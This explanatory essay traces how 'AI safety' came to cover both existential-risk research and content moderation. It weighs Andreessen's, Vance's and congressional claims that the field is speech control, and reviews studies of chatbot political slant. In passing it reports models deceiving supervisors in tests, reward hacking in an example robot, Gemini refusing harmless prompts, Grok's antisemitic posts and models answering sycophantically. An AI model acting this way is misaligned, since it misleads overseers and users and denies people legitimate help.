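# The claim that "AI safety" means speech control and censorship

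## How "AI safety" came to name two kinds of work

Since 2023, American conservatives and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have claimed that "AI safety" means speech control. They say that people working under that name are continuing social media content moderation (removing, limiting or labelling posts because of their content), and that this work gives one political faction control over what AI systems may output.

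The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "AI safety" means. In its narrow use, the phrase means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. In its broad use, it means preventing any harm from AI, such as biased software, false news stories and abusive chatbots. Someone with the broad sense in mind may well think that a researcher who talks about extinction has changed the subject.

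### Moderators and existential-risk researchers

Online platforms used the word "safety" in their own sense long before chatbots. A trust and safety department writes and enforces the rules on what a platform's users may post, covering content such as pornography, harassment and racist abuse. In a typical task, a user reports a video as hateful, and a reviewer checks it against the written policy and decides whether to leave it up, take it down or add a warning label. Reviewers are judging content, and those with different politics will sometimes disagree.

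Existential-risk researchers study the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they worry mainly about what a capable system might do. In a typical experiment, they give a model a goal in a simulated workplace and a reason to hide something from its supervisors, then see whether it deceives them. They use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, says its alignment research examines how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve that. This second kind of work does not require an opinion on which political views a chatbot may express.

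### How the phrase widened

Existential-risk researchers took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. David Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, describes this as an effort to make their subject respectable by broadening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger, a long-time member of that community who was a founding research director of the British institute, offers this only as an insider's reading of the motive.

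Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. (Dario Amodei, then at Google, now runs the AI company Anthropic.) The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make some other error in building it. Its main illustration is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot were rewarded for seeing no messes, it might switch off its own vision. It might also knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to clean. The paper also covers how to supervise a system whose work is too time-consuming to check often, and how to keep a system reliable in surroundings unlike the ones it trained in. The paper says these problems can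 be discussed without invoking superintelligent machines, which is the broadening Krueger has in mind.

In 2016 the meaning of "AI safety" broadened towards engineering, covering cars and robots but not yet speech. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, expressed strong support for work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated those subjects as a different class of problem from the one it addressed.

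People who studied biased algorithms mostly worked in another field, AI ethics. Krueger recalls that some in the safety community grouped ethics with self-driving cars as "short-term safety", although the two had almost nothing to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics research are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by vocabulary: 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 a mixture. About 83% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Sorting by keyword is rough, and half of the authors with two or more papers had used both vocabularies. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a single research movement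 under two names. The study covers only academic papers, and companies arranged the work differently.

As "safety" grew vaguer, existential-risk researchers wanted a more exact word. According to Krueger in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, they coined "alignment" for their central concern, the hard technical problem of building a system that people could trust with power and that would not act against them. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis says that "alignment" had by then overtaken "safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk. The older usage survived. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still defines AI safety narrowly, as the field that deals with the long-term risks of creating artificial general intelligence.

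The meaning of "alignment" then widened too, because of language models. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type the start of a list, with "strawberry" and "orange" already translated, and let the model continue it. Alignment techniques made such tricks unnecessary, chiefly through fine-tuning, a later stage of training that shapes how a model answers, often with human ratings of its replies. Engineers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what we want.

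Krueger thinks this blurs two distinctions. One is between getting a model to do what people want and getting it to *want* to do so. The other is between a system that behaves as intended, which Krueger calls intent alignment, and one that acts on a person's values, or value alignment. A translation program needs only intent alignment. Value alignment raises the question of whose values, which could turn an argument about extinction into one about politics. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose 2023 essay is an early statement of the speech-control charge, uses "alignment" for efforts to prevent social harms from AI output.

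That use had some basis in what companies were doing. Krueger writes that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first alignment and safety efforts on language models. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), gives a technical reason for treating bias and catastrophic misuse together. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both were in its training text. The remedies also overlap. Whether a company wants its chatbot to refuse a request for nerve gas or for a racist joke, its developers can filter the training text, fine-tune the model, or screen inputs and outputs, and somebody has to write down what the model should refuse.

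After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began using "AI safety" for a much wider range of concerns. In the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported that for most of the previous decade only a small group had used the phrase, to refer to largely theoretical catastrophes. People working on algorithmic bias or surveillance, he reported, had until recently considered themselves part of other fields. By early 2024, even which ethnicities an image generator should depict counted as an AI safety question. Some writers wanted the new meaning to replace the old one. In *What is 'AI alignment'?*, Snoswell (2023) listed bias, misuse and labour exploitation as the concrete safety issues and called alignment a speculative lens that misses them. Several existential-risk researchers objected to the broader meaning, but governments were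 already building institutions based on it.

### The institutes and Google

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), lists the institute's tasks, which included developing standards for testing advanced models, but also authenticating AI-generated content, mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. Albergotti found that the mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

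The following spring a committee that advised the White House urged the institute to keep it that way. The central finding of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) is that "AI safety is expansive." The members, who came from universities, civil society and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, counted both discrimination and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as part of it. One of their examples shows why the two kinds of work are hard to separate. A self-driving car that fails to recognise darker-skinned people as pedestrians has a bias problem that also puts those people at risk of being hit. Two other examples, phishing messages written with a language model and AI in targeted warfare, fit neither content moderation nor an extinction scenario.

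The commerce secretary released the institute's own plan that May. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) gives three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting the organisations that work on it. The obstacles it names include a lack of standard measurements for the most advanced models and immature testing methods. None of this gave the institute authority over what a chatbot may say. A critic could still point to discrimination and the authentication of AI-made content, which are close to matters that platforms and their users had fought over for years.

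Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute a day after the American announcement, and there the range was explicit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), staff would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper, sets out what they would probably test first:

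- whether a model helps criminals or attackers, for instance with cybercrime, weapons or large disinformation campaigns
- effects on society, including biased outputs, manipulation, damage to trust in institutions and systemic discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them
- signs that humans could lose control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

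The same paper says the institute has no regulatory power and is not responsible for decisions about releasing a model. The institute could examine biased outputs, but it could not order a company to change them.

In 2025 the minister responsible renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister told Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias", and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The word "centre" leaves room for some work on bias, which had been part of one of the institute's four priority areas on paper, however much staff time it took up.

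Google went further than either government by reorganizing its staff. The problem of definitions had already come up there in 2021, when the company put its responsible-AI teams under a single leader, Marian Croak. She asked whose definition of fairness or safety to use, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). By early 2024 Google had moved 90% of an ethics group called the Responsible Innovation Team into its Trust and Safety department, according to a company spokesman whom Albergotti cites. That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* (2024) that responsibility teams had recently moved into the central Trust and Safety team, where the company was investing more in AI testing. The responsible-AI teams in Google's research division went instead to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that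 builds its models.

The transfer is about the best organisational evidence that AI safety is moderation renamed, because a large platform put people who reviewed AI for ethical problems into the department that polices users' posts. But those people came from an ethics group, so the transfer isn't evidence about existential-risk researchers. Google has since reorganised again. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a responsibility team of roughly 90 people leaving DeepMind for the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. The headline uses "safety team" and the article uses "responsibility team", so the terminology is still unsettled.

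### The case for the broad meaning

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that "AI safety" began as a narrow term. She argued in *Science* in 2023 that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe therefore means protecting those values too. In a reply to Albergotti the next year, she wrote that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on that work, and that the definition was broad throughout. By her account, the British institute tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future systems, while the American government kept the older sense, which covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.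 She noted that these causes all have some support in both parties.

Parts of this are doubtful. The British founding paper does cover only advanced AI, but it lists discrimination and privacy among the things to test. Krueger and Albergotti both remember "AI safety" as a phrase used by a small circle worried about catastrophe. Nelson's account of the work is better supported than the account of the term, since academics and platform staff were trying to protect people from automated systems well before ChatGPT, whatever they called it. Nelson also credits trust and safety teams with helping to found AI safety, a connection that critics allege as a scandal.

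Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy belongs to the field as much as work on terrorism and runaway machines. They base their argument on which concept of AI safety would be the best one to have, not on who used the term first. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

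On the first test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the narrow definition, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, excludes too much. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and methods for making a model robust or reading its internal workings have no special connection to extinction. Some catastrophes are also familiar harms at a larger scale, as when AI undermines democratic processes so thoroughly that people permanently lose political power. On the second test, they argue that a field organised around future catastrophe will automatically give present harms lower priority and keep experts on those harms out of policy discussions. It may also let companies talk about safety while they resist effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

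The obvious worry is that work on catastrophe would lose out in such a large field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it could be expected to reduce more harm. That is fair up to a point, but they also suspect that such work will not turn out to have more merit than other work, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks human survival is at stake.

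A footnote contains the more important admission for the dispute over speech. Safety work in their sense, they write, assumes that the outcome it targets is harmful and that researchers with enough information can measure whether it has occurred. Work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. This hardly matters for bomb-making instructions, because almost everybody agrees that they are harmful. But their definition also covers misinformation and hateful content, where people disagree about which statements are harmful, and it leaves open who decides.

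## The argument that AI safety is speech control

Marc Andreessen made an early and influential version of this argument in June 2023, in an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He sat on Facebook's board, so he had watched the fights over content moderation from inside a platform. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

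Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, takes up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. The speech argument is his answer to the fear of a ruined society, which he sums up as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." It has five steps:

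1. Concern about harmful AI output branched off from the older fear of killer AI, and partly took over that movement.
2. Governments and activists spent years pressing social media companies to suppress hate speech and misinformation, and the same demands are now moving to AI.
3. Any framework for restricting speech grows, even if it begins with material that nearly everyone finds terrible.
4. The people behind both trust and safety and "AI alignment" belong to a narrow American coastal elite, whose morality most of the world does not share.
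5. AI will probably become the "control layer for everything in the world", so the rules on what it may say matter far more than the rules on social media.

He concludes that readers should not "let the thought police suppress AI".

### Whether one movement grew out of the other

Andreessen distinguishes existential-risk researchers from people who worry about offensive output, though not consistently. He calls the extinction-focused group the original AI safety people, reports that they are frustrated by the change of subject, and mentions their proposal to rename their own topic "AI notkilleveryoneism". He argues that their fear is a category error because software is not alive and has no goals. He also calls their position untestable and their movement a cult, but he doesn't accuse them of censorship. He blurs the groups when he treats "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher"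 as a single profession whose members are "paid to be doomers".

Andreessen's history of the vocabulary is less accurate. He writes that the terminology recently changed from "AI safety", used by people who feared that AI would kill us, to "AI alignment", used by people worried about social harms. According to Krueger, existential-risk researchers coined "alignment" as a name for their central technical problem. One of Andreessen's links in this passage leads to a Future of Life Institute page about aligning AI with human values, and the institute campaigns on extinction risk. He was right that the word had spread, but a reader who takes his definition literally will mistake a researcher studying whether models deceive their operators for someone who wants to ban opinions.

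"Branched off" is also doubtful. Most researchers on algorithmic bias came from the separate field of AI ethics, so they ended up sharing a label with the group concerned about extinction without having split from that group.

### Whether the demands moved from social media to AI

This step is the best supported of the five. Google's transfer of ethics staff to trust and safety and Alondra Nelson's account of the field's origins both support it. Andreessen links to another example, a Stanford Internet Observatory page on how propagandists might use language models in disinformation campaigns and how to reduce the risk. The Observatory had studied manipulation on social media and was applying the same concern to AI.

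Andreessen overstates his case when he calls algorithmic bias the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. Some work on bias concerns what a chatbot writes, but much of it concerns decisions and perception. For example, fixing a self-driving car that fails to recognise darker-skinned pedestrians does not restrict anyone's speech.

### Whether restrictions always grow

Andreessen accepts that any platform that carries or generates speech, including AI, will have some limits. He writes that "there is no absolutist free speech position", because every country makes some content illegal and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a framework for restricting speech exists, government agencies and pressure groups will demand ever more suppression, and that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".

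To show that, someone would have to choose a set of new speech rules before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then follow all of them for years. They would also have to separate growth caused by political pressure from growth caused by new kinds of abuse. Andreessen offers one case, social media over about a decade, and he allows for "certain exceptions" to it, with links to Twitter and Substack. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the year before and loosened its rules, so at least one set of rules had shrunk. Laws against child pornography, which Andreessen accepts are needed, are also a problem for his argument. They are decades old, and he gives no example of their growing into bans on opinion.

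He adds that the censors will go as far as committing "nakedly felony crimes". The links in that passage lead to two federal civil-rights statutes, which define offences, and not to a conviction under either.

It is still plausible that people will keep asking for more restrictions once there is somebody to ask, though this is a weaker claim. It gives outsiders a good reason to compare each version of a company's rules with the last. If AI companies were on the slippery slope, successive models would decline a growing share of lawful political requests.

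In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs answers this step with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum* (the misuse of a thing does not rule out its proper use). Otherwise, he writes, "we could have no laws at all". The maxim is a good reply to anyone who wants no rules, but a weaker one to Andreessen, who accepts some rules and predicts that nobody will be able to stop them from expanding.

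### Whether the same people run both

Andreessen doesn't say how many people work in trust and safety or in alignment, or how many have done both. His evidence for public opinion is a link to a *New York Times* opinion piece about a poll on free speech in America, which can't show what "most people in the world" think. A shared social background also wouldn't show a shared plan, though it would be a fair reason to ask whose values a chatbot reflects.

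Jacobs thinks it is clear that the people concerned about AI don't also want speech codes on social media. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he says "ain't exactly woke". Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI will kill everyone, and Andreessen's essay attacks his call to enforce limits, by airstrike if necessary.

Jacobs is right about Yudkowsky, but his objection only partly applies to Andreessen, who had already set the extinction group apart and used "AI alignment" to mean the other group. The objection works better against people who repeat the argument without that distinction, or who use "alignment" in its usual technical sense and assume that the accusation still applies.

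### The control layer, and who holds it

The claim about stakes is a forecast that if people come to deal with schools, doctors and government offices through AI systems, whoever decides what those systems may say will have more influence than any social media moderator. A conservative and a progressive could both accept this, and each would worry about the other being in charge. The forecast makes it more important to know whether today's restrictions are political, but it isn't evidence either way.

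Andreessen's prediction that AI will run everything also fits badly with the rest of his essay. A few pages earlier, when he answers the fear of killer AI, he compares AI to a toaster, a machine that people own and control. Jacobs complains throughout his notes that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit the argument, and this is a fair example. A system that served as the control layer for everything would need to be reliable as well as politically neutral, and existential-risk researchers study reliability.

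In the essay, Andreessen also objects to the financial motives of some supporters of AI regulation. He borrows an old idea from economics, that Prohibition was supported both by Baptists, who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and by bootleggers, who got rich when legal sales stopped. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that would protect a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. This objection could be right even if no safety rule ever affected speech.

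### Andreessen's second version, and Congress

By late 2024 Andreessen had endorsed Donald Trump and given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting him, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He put the charge more strongly in that interview, with Bari Weiss, which UnHerd (2024) quotes him as using to say that AI companies "were born as censorship machines". He said they had watched social media companies take a decade to build such a machine and decided to "do it up front". He called the result "100% intentional", citing the black George Washington that Google's image generator had produced. He also thought political control of AI was perhaps a million times more dangerous than political control of social media.

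In his 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that restrictions grew step by step under pressure from governments and activists, but in 2024 he argued that the companies' own employees had wanted them from the start. His evidence was that large groups of people in these companies decide on policies, write them down and encode them into the systems. That is true, and it shows that the companies intend to have rules. It doesn't show that they intend every result, because a model can apply a written rule in ways the companies never expected.

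None of the remarks that UnHerd quotes distinguishes existential-risk researchers from anyone else, but Andreessen was aware of the division. A month earlier, in their podcast episode *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, he and Horowitz had discussed growing conflicts over censorship within the AI safety community (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024).

Republicans in Congress also argued that censorship was moving from social media to AI. Their main example was CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which Congress had created with broad bipartisan support to protect national security. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Biden administration turned it into "an unaccountable censorship agency" focused on social media, and "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were now turning to AI. The committee asked members to remember this before creating any new AI agency.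 If this account is right, CISA is a better example for Andreessen than any in his essay, because it is a public body whose mandate grew.

In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published a report on AI and censorship. In it, they quoted a sentence from the 2023 announcement of Britain's AI Safety Institute but cut the ending, where the UK government referred to humanity losing control of AI. The shortened quotation makes the institute's work seem much closer to content moderation than it was.

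The committee had not yet determined whether officials had coerced anyone. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, later wrote to sixteen technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Adobe, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He asked for their communications with the administration about moderating or suppressing content, to learn "how and to what extent" it had coerced or colluded with them.

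### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free from ideological bias and censorship, and AI policy would favour workers.

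When he criticised safety, he was mostly criticising caution. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He did not say which concerns should stay or mention extinction.

Vance also complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He said that protecting a child from a predator online was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. He accused foreign adversaries of using AI to rewrite history and censor speech, and warned that very large companies might dominate AI and use it to "censor or control users' thoughts".

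That last remark opens the passage where Vance came closest to Andreessen's argument. He immediately asked who was demanding the most aggressive regulation, and answered that it was very often companies that already led the market. When such a company asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask whom the regulations benefit. He then complained that governments, businesses and nonprofits had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", and gave Google's images as an example.

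So the large companies appear in both accusations, as would-be censors and as the people asking for safety rules. But Vance objected to the safety rules because they might protect the companies from competition, which is Andreessen's bootlegger argument. He never said that safety rules were a means of censorship. A listener who already believed they were could easily have heard him as saying so, because he made the two complaints less than a minute apart. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary, combined them when it described the speech as rejecting "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation.

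Vance also promised that his government would make sure AI systems developed in America were free from ideological bias and never restricted citizens' free speech. These goals are in tension, because officials would have to decide what counts as bias to guarantee that a private company's chatbot is unbiased. Andreessen had warned about that kind of power over AI output.

### Two institutes change their names

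Three days after the speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The UK Government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", a position that would likely have suited Vance. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that Britain had also joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's agreement.

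There is no direct evidence that the speech caused the change, although the timing suggests it might have. The announcement mentions the Paris summit only as a time reference. It also includes a new criminal misuse team, that team's partnership with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic. Officials are unlikely to have arranged all of this in the three days after the speech, but they may still have chosen the wording with Washington in mind.

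Officials gave security reasons for the new name, writing that it reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He added that the AI capabilities that mattered most to national security had clearly increased over the previous eighteen months. He explained that the government was still addressing bias through other parts of his department, for instance with a competition for ways to reduce discrimination.

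In the announcement, Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That may be true of how the staff spent their time, but the institute's published aims in 2023 had included bias and misinformation.

The government took bias and free speech out of the institute's focus but kept the possibility that AI itself might become dangerous. Citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The government could hardly have dropped one and kept the other if the work on dangerous AI had been a cover for the work on bias and speech. The change also counts against the idea that speech frameworks always grow, because here a government narrowed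 one, at least on paper.

The US government did mention censorship when it explained why it was renaming its AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had for too long been used as a guise for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

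Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the institute, which had no authority over what a chatbot could say. He called national security a pretext, but then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick gave a milder reason at an event on the evening of the remark. According to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted "a place where people voluntarily go" for analysis and standards.

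The centre's tasks overlap a good deal with the old institute's. The centre remains within NIST, the federal standards agency, and makes voluntary agreements with AI developers to test their models. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Discrimination and the authentication of AI-made content, two of the old institute's tasks, are missing from the list. The department added work on foreign competition, including assessments of hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. An examiner looking for foreign influence in a chatbot may well have to judge the politics of its answers.

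## What tests show about refusals and political slant in AI models

Researchers have been testing chatbots' answers for political slant since early 2023. On questionnaires, most models' answers lean left. Some researchers have also counted over-refusals, where a model declines a lawful and harmless request. Whether either finding supports the speech-control claim depends on how the model acquired the slant or the tendency to refuse.

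### How slant and refusals get into a model

A company builds a chatbot in stages, and politics can enter at any of them:

1. The model learns from its training text. If one side's arguments are more common there, the model's answers may lean the same way.
2. Fine-tuning makes the kinds of reply that human raters preferred more likely, so the raters' own tastes come through, including political ones.
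3. The company writes rules for how the model should behave and trains it to follow them, often with another model as the grader.
4. The company puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation. It can change these in minutes without retraining anything.
5. Separate software checks requests or finished answers and blocks some of them.

Policy staff have the most control over the written rules, hidden instructions and filters. They also influence the ratings, because raters usually work from company guidelines. They have much less control over the political balance of the training text, although engineers select and filter that text.

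Even a rule that calls for neutrality involves political choices, because the company that writes it has to decide which values to balance. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits Anthropic has trained its models to have since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views.

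### Google's images and Grok's posts

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot drew black Vikings and black Nazi soldiers and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused its image tool, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may not want a picture of football players, for example, to show only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than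 Google intended and refused harmless prompts it wrongly treated as sensitive.

This is Google's own defense, and Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant training, hidden instructions or both. But even here Google concedes part of what critics such as Andreessen and Vance allege, that it had a deliberate aim about how to represent people and that this aim changed what users got. The aim had nothing to do with extinction, and Raghavan's account doesn't support the further charge that Google wanted the absurd results.

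Musk's company xAI had the opposite problem with its chatbot Grok. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users.

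xAI had meant to loosen the model, and the instructions steered it all the same. Taking out a restriction doesn't uncover some neutral model underneath, because what remains still depends on the training text, the ratings and whatever instructions are left.

### Giving opinion polls to models

The early studies borrowed their method from polling. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they worked out how likely each model was to choose each answer, then compared those probabilities with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

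Their score for one question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers. W is the average number of steps that the answers in one spread would have to move along the scale (from "a great deal" to "not at all", for instance) to match the other spread. Identical spreads score 1, and spreads at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

On average, OpenAI's davinci, a base model with no fine-tuning, matched the views of conservatives and liberals about equally, scoring 0.773 and 0.774. Text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, scored 0.683 and 0.721, so it matched both groups less well, and conservatives less well than liberals. Across the nine models, Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback was associated with a shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, for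 example, but it was an exception to the pattern on religion, where it expressed conservative views.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado similarly found that most of the 24 chat models tested scored left of centre on standard political tests, while five base models did not. But the base models' answers were so incoherent that Rozado called their results inconclusive. Rozado also showed that a little fine-tuning could move a model to almost any political position.

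A 2024 experiment by Suyash Fulay and colleagues suggests that raters and rule-writers may not be solely responsible for the shift. The researchers trained reward models, the automatic scorers that companies use in fine-tuning, on collections of true and false statements. The models came to prefer left-leaning statements, although nobody had deliberately taught them anything about politics. The collections may have contained unnoticed political material, or the models may have already learned to associate one side with accuracy. In either case, a company could end up with a slanted model without writing any political rules.

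### How far to trust a forced choice

Polls and quizzes make a model pick from a list of answers, which few users ask it to do. Paul Röttger and colleagues warned in 2024 that models' answers to the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, change when researchers reword the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a larger test using the same quiz, with eight open models, 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected their results.

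Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 strongly partisan Pew questions to six models. When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%, partly because it was already high. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Most took the questioner for a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

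The political lean is therefore real under ordinary test conditions, but it arises partly because the models answer as if to please a professor. The complaint about slant still has force, since a user who states no politics may get the same default answers.

A model's apparent political slant can change when it votes on concrete proposals instead of answering a questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that members of the Swiss parliament had also completed, and all 66 landed left of the parliamentary centre. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and had them vote yes or no. Eight of these models agreed most with centrist parties. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than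 ideology. GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss public's vote 97.9% of the time, but a model could do that without any political judgement if the results were in its training data.

### What people see in ordinary use

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most of the models as leaning left, and on many questions Democrats also saw a left slant. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant. This is good evidence about users' trust in the models, though people can also see an accurate answer as slanted.

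OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests that autumn. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving personal opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the worst older model scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

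OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because most people ask about other subjects, such as recipes or code, the share among political answers must be higher. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, objected that its own neutrally worded questions had drawn biased answers. But one of those questions required a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for a government shutdown, which is a forced choice of the kind Röttger distrusts.

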